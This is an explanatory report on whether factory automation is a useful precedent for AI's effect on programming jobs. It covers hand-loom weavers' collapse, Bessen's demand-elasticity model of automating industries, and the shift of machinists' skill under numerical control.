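# Factory Automation as a Precedent for AI in Programming: Jobs, Job Quality and Who Bears the Losses

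## What is being compared, and the terms needed to compare it

Automation means having a machine or a program do a task that a person was paid to do. Factory owners have automated work on a large scale since the 1770s, when new machines began to spin cotton into yarn. Economists and historians have studied the effects on workers in weaving, steel, cars and other industries. In the 2020s AI systems became able to write computer programs, and commentators used the history of factory automation to predict what will happen to programmers.

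They reach different forecasts. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who studies how AI affects office workers, likens the prospects of white-collar America to the collapse of its manufacturing employment. Quartz's *White-collar dread is everywhere*, which reported the comparison, puts the loss at roughly eight million blue-collar jobs over three decades. Kinder also points out an important difference in Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption*. Generative AI, which produces text and code, affects people who do cognitive work at a computer, while factory machines replaced manual workers, at the opposite end of the workforce.

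Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (June 2026) uses the same history to make a more limited point, that a large sector can shrink while the job market as a whole stays healthy. In 2006 American unemployment averaged 4.6% and the country had millions more jobs than in 2000, yet factories employed 18% fewer people, a loss of 3 million jobs. Axios finds a similar pattern today, with employment in finance, information and professional and business services down 2% from its peak in April 2023 while employment everywhere else grew 3.7%. The overall market has held up since the article appeared, with unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The analogy is weakened by the fact that Axios blames the factory losses on recession, trade with China and offshoring, none of which is automation.

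Optimists draw the opposite conclusion from the record, that automation has always ended in more jobs. George (2026) argues in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* that pessimists commit the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that the world contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. Farming employed about a third of Americans in the early 20th century and about 2% in 2017, and later generations found work in factories, shops, hospitals and offices. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, applies the argument to software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* that Huang expects companies that automate coding to hire more engineers, because they have such a long backlog of ideas. Both men have a financial interest in AI. George works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm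 that invests in it, and Nvidia sells the chips it runs on.

The optimists can also point to a long run of false alarms. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* collects several, but they failed for different reasons. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and no such machines appeared. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Of the two predictions, only Hinton's is evidence about what happens to a trade once the technology works.

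The English economist David Ricardo was at first optimistic about machinery, telling the House of Commons in 1819 that it "did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later, after power looms had ruined many handweavers, he added a chapter to his main work conceding that machinery could "deteriorate the condition of the labourer". Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, treat this reversal as a lesson for AI.

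### Three questions that the comparison runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions, as one of George's examples shows. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as they did in 2000, but the economy did not run short of work, since the share of the population in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same. The agents who stayed did better, with average weekly earnings at travel agencies rising from 87% of the overall average to 99%. These figures don't show what happened to the agents who left. George writes that they found work elsewhere, but infers this from the national employment rate, which would be the same if many of them had retired early or taken worse jobs while other people were hired.

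The number of jobs is only the first question, and it must be answered separately for the trade and for the whole economy.

Job quality covers pay, security, skill, control over the pace and method of work, safety and prospects of advancement. It can fall without anyone being dismissed. In an example Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gave Quartz, a junior lawyer who could once demand 20% of the fees they billed now bills more but takes 10%, because the firm can point to AI if the lawyer asks for more.

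Losses can fall on incumbents, the workers who already hold a job in the trade or firm when automation arrives, or on entrants, who are usually young and looking for their first job in it. An industry can protect one group at the expense of the other.

### How automation raises and lowers the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) provide the standard vocabulary for the first question in *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines, and ask how a new technology changes that division. An invented workshop can illustrate the three effects that matter.

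Ten people in a workshop make 100 wooden chairs a week. Six cut the parts, and four assemble and finish the chairs. The owner buys a machine that cuts all the parts. To make 100 chairs a week, the workshop now needs only the four assemblers. The loss of the other six jobs is the **displacement effect**, the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task.

The chairs now cost less to make, so the owner lowers the price by 30%, and customers buy 150 a week. Assembling 150 chairs takes six people, so two jobs come back. This is an example of the **productivity effect**, in which automation makes a product cheaper and people buy more of it or of other things. A customer who would have bought a chair anyway can spend the savings on a restaurant meal, which creates work for cooks rather than chair makers.

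The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Here it is about 1.7, which is a strong response, but the workshop still employs only six people in its old tasks. The machine cut the labour in each chair by 60% but the price by only 30%, because the price also has to cover timber and the machine itself. To employ ten people in the old tasks again, the workshop would have to sell 250 chairs a week.

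Precise cutting also lets the owner offer made-to-measure chairs for the first time. The workshop hires two people to visit customers and draw up designs, and one to program and maintain the machine. These three jobs come from the **new-task effect**, the rise in demand for labour when technology creates work that did not exist before, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. The workshop ends with nine workers, one fewer than it started with.

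Different numbers would have produced a bigger workshop or a much smaller one. If the machine had been only slightly cheaper than the six cutters, the price of chairs would barely have fallen, customers would have bought no more of them, and without new tasks the workshop would have stayed at four people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and suggest automated customer service as an example. A mediocre machine can be worse for total employment than a brilliant one, because both immediately displace the six cutters but the mediocre one saves too little money to create work for them elsewhere.

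In this framework the gains need not outweigh the losses, so the claim that they always have needs evidence. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects for the United States, measuring demand for labour by the total pay of private-sector workers per head of population. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Total pay per head still grew by 1.33% a year in the later period, down from 2.5% in the earlier one, but it hardly grew after 2000.

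These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement from falls in labour's share of an industry's income that changes in wages and the cost of capital cannot explain, so their figure may include the effects of other changes that weaken workers' position, such as the offshoring of labour-intensive steps. Even so, the estimates make it hard to assume that jobs always recover after automation, since new tasks offset the full loss for forty years but only about half of it afterwards.

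### Where the losses fall

The small fall from ten workers to nine is the net result of six people losing their work and five new jobs appearing, and the new jobs need not go to the same people. A cutter might learn to assemble, but the owner may prefer to hire a trained designer. If the cutters had held their jobs for a long time, economists would call them displaced workers.

The owner could instead have stopped replacing cutters as they retired. No incumbent would lose a job and no layoff would appear in the statistics, but school-leavers who would have learned to cut chair parts would have to look for other work. Entrants can also lose out indirectly. Aaron Terrazas, a former chief economist of the jobs site Glassdoor, suspects that new graduates are competing less with AI than with people who have two to four years' experience and are now seeking more junior jobs.

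Some places can lose even when the country as a whole gains. If the new design jobs are in a city and the workshop was in a small town, the town's shops lose business and its house prices fall when the cutters lose their jobs. Unemployment in Detroit and other manufacturing cities was well above the national rate for years. In Fortune (2026), the researcher Chakravorti expected AI to displace workers mainly on the coasts and in the "knowledge belts" around universities.

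Members of the last group need not work in the trade at all. Where automation raises productivity and wages, employers in services that still need many hours of human work, such as child care, have to raise pay too to keep their staff. Their prices then rise relative to those of factory goods. A household that buys a lot of child care and few factory goods may end up worse off even though the average household gains.

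### The size of the two workforces

American factory employment peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979 and had fallen to 11.5 million by December 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It dropped in each of five recessions and never fully recovered from any of them. In May 2026 it stood at 12.6 million, out of 159 million U.S. jobs.

Programmers are a much smaller group. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses a US Labor Department database that rates how important programming is to each occupation, and classifies those above a cut-off as coding-intensive. These occupations made up about 3.7% of American employment in 2022. Software developers are the largest of them, but the group also includes database administrators, statistical assistants and astronomers, so it is somewhat wider than what most people mean by programmers. The same share of today's employment would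 be a little under six million jobs.

Factories lost more jobs between 1979 and 2009 than there are people in the whole coding workforce. Programming could shrink drastically without much effect on the national unemployment rate, so that rate is a poor guide to how programmers are faring. Speed has to be compared separately, because the factory losses took thirty years.

### What programmers do, and what the tools do

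Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Programmers also find out what clients need, design the software, test it, and repair and extend it for years afterwards. The official task list for software developers emphasizes design and client meetings so heavily that it implies developers hardly code at all. Crane and Soto had to overrule it, because developers' own descriptions of their work show that they code a great deal.

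Huang's distinction between tasks and jobs depends on a job containing a mixture of tasks. In the chair workshop, cutting was somebody's whole job, so mechanizing it eliminated whole jobs. A programmer does the equivalent of both cutting and assembling, so automating one of them would not eliminate the occupation, though it could still reduce the number of people in it. If a machine took over 60% of the work of each of ten people, four would be enough to do the rest, unless customers wanted more work done or new tasks arose.

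The effect also depends on the kind of tool. A coding assistant suggests code or answers questions while a programmer writes the program. Crane and Soto regard assistants as complements to programmers because assistants let each programmer finish tasks faster. Whether firms then need more or fewer programmers depends on how much additional software people want at the lower cost. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task by itself, including running and testing the code. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they can work in large teams. A programmer using an agent spends the time deciding what to ask for and whether to accept the result, rather than writing the program.

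## Job growth and decline in weaving, steel and car making

### How high pay for weavers led to the power loom

Until the 1770s, British women spun yarn on spinning wheels and weavers made it into cloth on hand looms, both working at home. Inventors mechanized spinning first, which benefited weavers for a generation. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, so merchants needed far more people to weave it. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of weavers peaked at nearly 250,000 around 1810–20. By the early 19th century, one British man in ten was weaving cotton.

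Allen works out hand-loom weavers' pay from the price of a standard piece of cotton cloth. He subtracts the cost of the yarn and the merchant's expenses, then multiplies the remainder by the number of pieces a good weaver could finish in a week. Around 1770 a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. In the weavers' "golden age", roughly 1793 to 1814, they earned two or three times as much, because their skill had suddenly become scarce.

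High pay also made weaving worth mechanizing. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, took up the problem in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on looms that never made a profit. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, it averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65.

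It could compete for three reasons. First, another new machine coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom, which saved so much time that one worker and an assistant could mind two looms. At 35 picks each, two looms made 70, slightly more than a hand weaver. Second, the factory ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, while Allen assumes that a weaver at home worked for nine and a half. Third, the factory owner hired women, who earned less than hand weavers.

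Even so, Horrocks' loom barely covered its costs. Allen calculates that a mill needed looms running at about 38 picks a minute to earn a 15% return, the top of the range investors expected. If weavers had earned no more than building labourers, hand-woven cloth would have been about a tenth cheaper, and a power loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to compete. By Allen's dating, looms did not reach that speed until 1822. He concludes that without the golden age the power loom might never have been invented.

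The history of Irish linen supports a weaker version of this claim, that expensive labour speeds up the adoption of a machine that already exists. Linen makers in Ulster could have used cotton power looms with small changes, but Irish labour was so cheap that they went on weaving by hand through the 1840s. The famine then killed or drove out much of the workforce, wages rose, and in the 1850s the manufacturers bought power looms. This history is not evidence that nobody would have invented the machine if labour had stayed cheap.

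Engineers kept improving power looms after mills began using them. Speeds rose to about 76 picks a minute in 1822, 100 by 1836, 130 in 1842 and 200 by 1860, which was three times the pace of a good hand weaver.

### The collapse in weavers' pay

By the middle of the 19th century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver. Allen puts the turning point in weavers' pay after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815 and the collapse in the 1820s. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, date the collapse earlier, using wage figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. In Wood's figures, hand weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Adjusted for prices, it more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

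The date affects how much of the fall in pay the power loom could have caused. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 hand weavers, and the two kinds of loom were roughly equally fast, so machines can have made only a small part of the country's cotton cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson nonetheless treat the power loom as the main cause. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall, since weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and the number of hand weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 while their pay was dropping. The power loom's effect is clearer after 1820. Mills had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and weavers' pay never recovered.

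In one Lancashire district, near Colne, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833, according to Wood's figures. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, the family had nearly 47 shillings left for food, clothes and everything else in 1814, and less than 8 in 1833. A trade depression in 1825–27 left perhaps 50% to 75% of hand weavers with too little work or none, according to the Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers*, a study of the weavers' uprising in east Lancashire in April 1826.

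Hand weavers' pay fell long before their jobs disappeared. By Wood's count, Britain had as many hand weavers in 1831 as in 1820, so the number of jobs did not yet show the damage to the trade. As merchants cut the price they paid per piece, weavers made up some of the loss by working more. People who had reportedly worked four days a week in the good years were working six by the 1830s, for 14 to 16 hours a day.

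### Why an automating industry can add jobs

American cotton mills adopted the power loom in 1814 and kept adding workers for about a century. Employment also grew for decades in steel after American firms adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and in car making after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. All three industries later lost jobs. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth, and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in steelmaking.

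*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) examines why employment in these industries rose and then fell. In cotton, the change came from how much more cloth people bought as it became cheaper. During the 19th century, output per worker in American cotton rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so making the cloth took a little over three times as much labour at the end of the century as at the beginning. The pace of automation can't explain why employment rose and then fell, because output per hour in cotton grew by about 3% a year both in the 19th century, when jobs were multiplying, and over the whole period to 1995.

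Bessen's model has four steps.

1. Output equals the number of workers multiplied by what each produces: q = A × L, where q is yards of cloth, L is workers and A is output per worker.
2. Competition drives the price down to the cost of the labour in each yard: p = w/A, where w is the wage. If a worker earns $10 a day and makes 5 yards, a yard costs $2. If the same worker makes 10 yards, it costs $1.
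3. Mills make as much cloth as people want at that price, an amount written D(p). Since A × L = D(p), the number of workers is L = D(p)/A.
4. Suppose output per worker rises by 1%. Each yard now needs about 1% less labour, which reduces employment by 1%. The price also falls by about 1%, so people buy about ε percent more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The overall change in employment is therefore ε − 1 percent.

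Employment grows if the elasticity ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the terms used for the chair workshop, the productivity effect within the industry is larger than the displacement effect when ε is above 1.

Bessen estimates that the price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 by 1995. If output per worker rises by 10% in a mill town with 1,000 workers, the price of cloth falls by about 9%. At the 1810 elasticity, people buy 22.5% more cloth, so the town needs 1.225/1.1 times as many workers, or about 1,114. At the 1995 elasticity, people buy only 0.2% more cloth, and the town needs about 911 workers.

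| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Jobs per 1% productivity gain | Elasticity at the end | Jobs per 1% productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +1.13% | 0.02 (1995) | −0.98% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +2.49% | 0.16 (1982) | −0.84% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +5.77% | 0.15 (2007) | −0.85% |

These estimates come from the two ends of a fitted curve, where such curves are least reliable. The car figure for 1910 is the least certain, since Bessen had no suitable price series for cars and took that year's production from Wikipedia. The decline in elasticity is much better established than the exact values. A simpler statistical test on the same data also rejects a constant elasticity in all three industries.

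### Why demand runs out

Bessen writes that the average American adult owned one set of clothes early in the 19th century, because cloth was expensive and families made much of it at home. When the price fell, people bought a second set, and then a third. By the middle of the 20th century most people had full closets and extra cloth went into curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts did little to increase demand.

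His explanation builds on an idea of the 19th-century French engineer Jules Dupuit, that people put the same material to many uses and value some far more than others. In a simple example, a bolt of cloth has 100 possible uses, worth $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $100, and people buy a bolt for every use worth more than the price. At $90 they buy 10 bolts, and a 10% price cut, to $81, raises sales to 19. At $10 they buy 90 bolts, and a 10% cut raises sales to only 91. If the price fell because each bolt took 10% less labour, the first cut would raise employment by 71% and the second would lower it by 9%.

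Bessen proves that, for several common distributions of the values, elasticity is above 1 when the price is high enough and below 1 when it is low enough. An industry that keeps automating should therefore gain jobs first and lose them later. Faster automation speeds up both stages, so jobs grow more quickly at first but start to decline sooner.

Bessen partly disagrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo, who expect the most harm to jobs from "so-so" technologies, which save little money. He objects that productivity in cotton and steel grew about as fast when those industries were gaining jobs as when they were losing them. The objection is sound for a single industry, but Acemoglu and Restrepo are mainly concerned with the whole economy.

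### How well the model's assumptions hold

The model assumes that the price falls as fast as the labour needed to make the product. In the chair workshop, the price fell only half as much. When other costs stay the same, demand has to respond more strongly to save the jobs. If labour makes up half of the price, a 1% saving in labour lowers the price by only 0.5%, so the price elasticity of demand has to be above 2 before employment grows. A firm without competitors could also keep the saving as profit.

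Bessen checked this assumption by comparing output per hour with the ratio of wages to prices, which should move together if the assumption is right. The correlation was 0.98 for cotton and 0.88 for steel, where the relationship broke down after 1974 because energy and materials became much more expensive. Any two series that rise steadily for over a century will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The size of the price falls is better evidence. Output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011, and the price of cloth, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a thousandfold. In these industries, most of the savings did reach customers.

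Another assumption is that machines make workers more productive without replacing them entirely. If a machine needed no workers, extra sales would create no jobs in making the product, however strongly demand responded. Complete replacement has been rare. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010. Many shrank and some disappeared, but he attributes only the disappearance of elevator operators mainly to automation. He limits his argument to the 10 or 20 years after the paper, since AI might later be able to do whole jobs in many more occupations.

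The basic model also leaves out foreign trade. Bessen adds imports to his measure of demand, but he has to end the analysis in 1982 for steel and 1995 for cotton because Americans were by then buying so much foreign steel and cloth in finished machines and clothes. He attributes 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80% of the steel jobs, to productivity growing faster than demand. For textile jobs lost after 1995, the share is about a third, because foreign clothing makers had taken much of the market that American mills supplied.

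Trade can also delay saturation. Cotton goods grew from 6% of British exports by value in 1784–86 to 42% in 1814–16, so British mills and weavers were clothing much of the world as well as Britain. Population growth has a similar effect. Bessen's elasticities describe demand per person, which he multiplies by the population to predict employment, so some of the new jobs in his three industries came from growth in the US population.

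The model fits the rise and fall of employment closely, but Bessen built it to explain a pattern he already knew, so he also tested it on different data. If demand for factory goods is nearer saturation than demand for services, computers should be worse for jobs in manufacturing than in other industries. Between 1984 and 2007, average computer use was associated with job losses of about 3% a year in manufacturing and job growth of about 1% a year in other industries. When he controlled for lasting differences between industries, computer use was no longer associated with job growth outside manufacturing, but manufacturing still did worse. The data support his claim that computers are worse for jobs in manufacturing, but only weakly support the idea that they created jobs in other industries.

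More recent evidence from several countries also suggests that many industries are past their turning point. Autor and Salomons (2018) studied four decades of data and found that automation reduced employment in the industries that automated. Growth in the industries that bought their products and higher spending across the economy made up for the lost jobs.

### Who got the new jobs

In Bessen's equation, a man at a hand loom and a young woman minding two power looms count as the same kind of labour, L. Total employment can therefore grow even if everyone who had a job at the start loses it. The employment figures that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce from Wood show that something close to this happened in British cotton.

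| Year | Factory workers, including spinners | Hand-loom weavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 60,000 | 108,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | 90,000 | 184,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 126,000 | 240,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 187,000 | 240,000 | 427,000 |
| 1839 | 259,000 | 135,000 | 394,000 |
| 1847 | 277,000 | 53,000 | 330,000 |
| 1862 | 452,000 | 3,000 | 455,000 |

The weaving industry employed nearly three times as many people in 1862 as in 1788, and by then hardly any of them wove by hand. But between 1831 and 1847, hand weaving lost 187,000 jobs while the factories added only 90,000, so total employment fell by almost a quarter. Employment was still below its 1831 level in 1856, and a weaver who was 30 in 1831 would have been about 60 by the time it recovered.

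Few of the new jobs went to the old weavers. According to Allen, the power loom cut costs partly by letting manufacturers replace highly paid men with low-paid women. Mills also employed many children. In 1820 Britain's factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs, against 240,000 hand weavers, so most hand weavers could not have got one even if they had wanted to. By 1833 there were still only 75,000. Some historians think that weavers could have moved and refused to. David Landes wrote of their "obstinacy and tenacity", and factory workers did earn about 25% more than hand weavers by 1820. Given the shortage of factory jobs, pride may explain why some men stayed at their looms in the 1830s, but it can't explain much of what happened before then.

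Pride was not an unreasonable motive, because factory work was worse in ways that wages don't measure. Hand weavers chose their own hours and saw themselves as selling cloth rather than labour. Families worked together, with younger children winding thread and older ones weaving, and they could stop to eat when they liked. In a mill, the owner set the pace and the hours. Factory workers also gained little from the industry's success. Their average weekly pay was 121 pence in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820. Hand weavers' pay fell so far over the same years that average pay across the cotton industry dropped from 200 pence to 108, while employment grew by a third.

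The weavers' golden age had depended on spinning machines that put hand spinners out of work. Hand spinning had employed about 700,000 people in Britain before the machines, mostly women, according to *A historical episode of job destroying technology* in Past & Present. Weaving is unlikely to have absorbed the spinners who lost their work, since even at its peak cotton hand weaving employed only about a third as many people as spinning once had. Economists of the time believed that it had absorbed them, which encouraged them to expect that later machines would be painless too. The paper finds that the growing factory districts had too little new work to replace the lost jobs, and that widespread unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s. Many spinners also lived in farming villages far from any mill. Allen quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who in the 1820s found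 Cotswold villages in decay because their women no longer had blanket yarn to spin.

Some of the people harmed by the growth of car making worked outside the industry. American factories produced 538,000 carriages, buggies and similar vehicles in 1914 and 34,000 in 1921. Carriage makers do not appear in Bessen's figures for the car industry, where employment was rising quickly.

Established workers do not always lose their jobs when a trade mechanizes. English bootmaking lost 152,000 craft jobs and gained 144,000 new jobs in the second half of the 19th century and the early 20th, according to a census study that Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) summarizes. Established bootmakers rarely lost their work, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it.

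The speed of the change may explain much of the difference. The bootmaking study covers sixty years, long enough for a generation of craftsmen to retire. The number of hand weavers fell from 240,000 to 40,000 in the nineteen years after 1831, far faster than retirement alone could have reduced it. People had also kept entering the trade long after pay began to fall, so it was at its most crowded when the power loom spread.

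## Computer-controlled machine tools and the machinist's skill

When American firms automated their machine tools after the Second World War, the machines still needed someone to tend them, whereas the power loom had taken over the hand weaver's whole job. Historians have therefore argued mostly about what kind of job remained. Some describe the change as deskilling, meaning that the job came to require less skill and judgement.

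### From the machinist's hands to a program

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal off a block to make a part of the right shape and size. Before automation, a machinist read the engineer's drawing, clamped the metal in place and guided the cut with cranks and levers. The machinist used touch, sound and sight to adjust the speed (how fast the metal or the cutter turned) and the feed (how fast the cutter advanced into the metal). In many factories engineers wrote out recommended settings, but machinists routinely changed them.

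Under numerical control, a programmer makes these decisions in advance. The historian David Noble describes the steps in *Social choice in machine design* (1979). The programmer turns the drawing into a mathematical description of the part, works out the cutter's path, and breaks it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a punched tape. The machine reads the tape and converts the code into electrical signals for the motors that move the cutter. In theory, the operator only has to load the metal, press a button and take out the finished part.

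John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated the first machine in 1952. In the mid-1970s manufacturers began building microprocessors into the controls, and engineers started calling the technology computer numerical control, or CNC. An operator can edit a program at a CNC machine without waiting for the office to prepare a new tape.

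### Braverman's deskilling thesis

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave the best-known account of deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which other writers have since applied to programmers. He argued that employers depend on skilled workers as long as nobody else knows how to do the job. From the 1880s, the engineer Frederick Taylor had tried to end that dependence by moving the planning of work into an office and giving workers detailed instructions. Braverman saw numerical control as a way to build Taylor's division of labour into the machine. He quotes a Renault engineer, Thilliez, who wrote in 1967 that numerical control "separates the intellectual work from the work of execution". A firm could then employ a few programmers and hire lower-paid workers to mind the machines.

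Braverman took much of his evidence from James Bright, a Harvard Business School researcher who studied 13 highly automated plants in the 1950s. Bright ranked machinery on 17 levels, from bare hands at the bottom to machines that correct their own actions at the top. He judged that the skill a worker needed rose until level 4, where the worker guides a power tool by hand, then fell from level 5 onward, and steeply from level 12. Machinists in the 1940s worked near the level that required the most skill.

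The curve fits mass production better than machine shops. Most of the plants Bright studied, which included a bakery, an oil refinery and two engine factories, made the same product over and over. A machine shop makes small batches of many different parts, and somebody has to plan each new one. Bright also rated only what operators contributed, so his curve leaves out any skill that moved to a programmer.

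Braverman argued that numerical control shifts skill and control from the machinist to people who answer more directly to management. Readers have often reduced him to the claim that all work is getting steadily simpler, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), although he called that claim too simple and wrote at length about the new occupations that capitalism creates.

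### A machine that copied the machinist

In *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011), Noble argues that firms could have automated machine tools and left the planning to machinists. General Electric and the toolmaker Gisholt developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Replaying the tape produced copies that Noble says were accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The method required no mathematicians or computers, and the machinist could correct mistakes while making the first part.

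Suppose a shop needs 50 identical brackets. Under hand control, a machinist cuts all 50. With record-playback, a machinist cuts the first and a less skilled operator minds the machine for the other 49. With numerical control, a programmer prepares the tape and the operator minds the machine for all 50. The machinist loses most of the work on the batch under either automated system. Noble acknowledges that the promoters of record-playback also wanted to rely less on skilled labour. But record-playback keeps the planning on the shop floor. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback machines at work in Britain in 1968. The machinists who used them had kept their old pay scale and their control of the process.

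Of the several reasons Noble gives for firms' preference for numerical control, he most emphasizes managers' desire for control. Machinists could hold back output to protect their piece rates or make work last, because managers did not know how fast a job could be done. A General Electric engineer who had worked on both numerical control and record-playback told Noble that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Someone at a demonstration asked instead for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do".

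General Electric had also just lost a bitter strike. In January 1946 its workers walked out across the country, including 15,000 in Schenectady, New York, and they won a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. The company's engineers began the record-playback project in Schenectady later that year.

The strike makes Noble's explanation plausible, but the events only partly fit it. General Electric's managers backed record-playback after losing the strike, but potential customers showed little interest. Noble's most direct evidence of why those customers turned it down is what engineers recalled decades later.

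### Cost, precision and the limits of deskilling

Aircraft makers had a technical reason to choose numerical control. The Air Force wanted complex parts, often in metals that were hard to cut, that required a cutter to move along four or five axes. Noble concedes that neither hand control nor record-playback could produce them, since record-playback could only repeat cuts that a machinist had first made by hand. Numerical control also promised larger savings on the templates and clamps that machinists needed for complicated shapes.

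Noble answers that machinists were capable of more than 90% of metalworking jobs, and that the Air Force effectively chose numerical control for the rest of the industry. It spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. It also pushed the industry to adopt APT, a programming language that required large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Noble argues that for a decade this held back simpler languages that small shops could have used.

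Japan's experience weakens this explanation. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that Japanese toolmakers in the 1960s also chose numerical control, though they designed cheaper, less precise machines for smaller manufacturers. They had government support, but their customers did not need aircraft parts. Numerical control evidently had commercial appeal of its own, although by then it had benefited from more than a decade of American development. *The shows and the flows* (Scranton, 2009) also gives military contracts a smaller role, tracing the later decline of American toolmakers mainly to new materials, such as plastics, and to the changing needs of car and aircraft makers.

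Managers often found that they still needed skilled operators. Cutters wear down, castings vary, and metal can spring back when it is unclamped, so a program that made one good part may spoil the next. Noble found that many firms first put unskilled people on the new machines, then upgraded the job when they saw their mistake. Operators also kept some control over the pace because a dial let them slow the feed. Noble often saw dials set at 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Others locked the dials, and then had trouble getting usable parts because operators could no longer make corrections.

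### Jobs and schooling in seven industries

Noble's evidence comes mainly from interviews, archives and visits to individual factories. Boustan and colleagues instead studied seven American metalworking industries between 1968 and 2007. They had no annual counts of CNC machines by industry, so they estimated each industry's exposure to the technology in three steps.

1. They took a 1958 survey of the tools each industry owned, before CNC existed.
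2. For each type of tool, they calculated what share of Japanese, German and Italian exports since 1971, by value, was computer-controlled.
3. They averaged those shares, giving more weight to the tools that the industry used most.

If an industry's tools were 60% lathes and 40% grinding machines, and 80% of exported lathes and 30% of exported grinding machines were computer-controlled, its exposure would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60%. Differences in exposure therefore come from the kinds of tools an industry used and how soon foreign makers computerized them, not from how eager American managers were to automate. By 1990 exposure was 38% in aircraft manufacturing and about 25% in car making. The measure correlates fairly well with actual use (0.74 in the three years with suitable data).

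Boustan and colleagues then tested whether industries whose exposure rose faster changed differently from the others. The table gives their estimates for an extra 10 percentage points of exposure, roughly the difference between the aircraft and car industries in 1990.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +9% |
| Total employment | −6% (could be chance) |
| Production workers | −11% |
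| Men who had not finished high school | −21% |
| Men with only a high school diploma | −14% |
| Men with a college degree | +18% |
| Non-union workers | −15% |
| Union members | No clear change |
| Share of men without a degree who were enrolled in college | +2.5 percentage points, against an average of about 5% |

*When computers took over the factory floor* (McEwen, 2025) reports that the final version of the study puts the productivity gain at 7%, with similar figures for production jobs and education.

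The estimate for total employment is fragile. An earlier draft, *Automation After the Assembly Line* (2022), reported that total employment rose. The analysis covers only seven industries, so a single industry can change the result. When precision instruments are left out, total employment falls by about 19% and the increase in jobs for graduates disappears. The loss of production jobs and the heavier losses among less-educated workers appear in every version of the revised analysis.

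Non-union workers also lost more than union members in each version, but the estimate for union members is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 15%. About 45% of metalworkers belonged to unions in the early 1970s. Boustan and colleagues suspect that unions bargained for job protection. When General Motors re-equipped its factory in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, for example, the car workers' union accepted the new machines in return for buyouts and job guarantees. Another possibility is that unionized firms adopted CNC more slowly.

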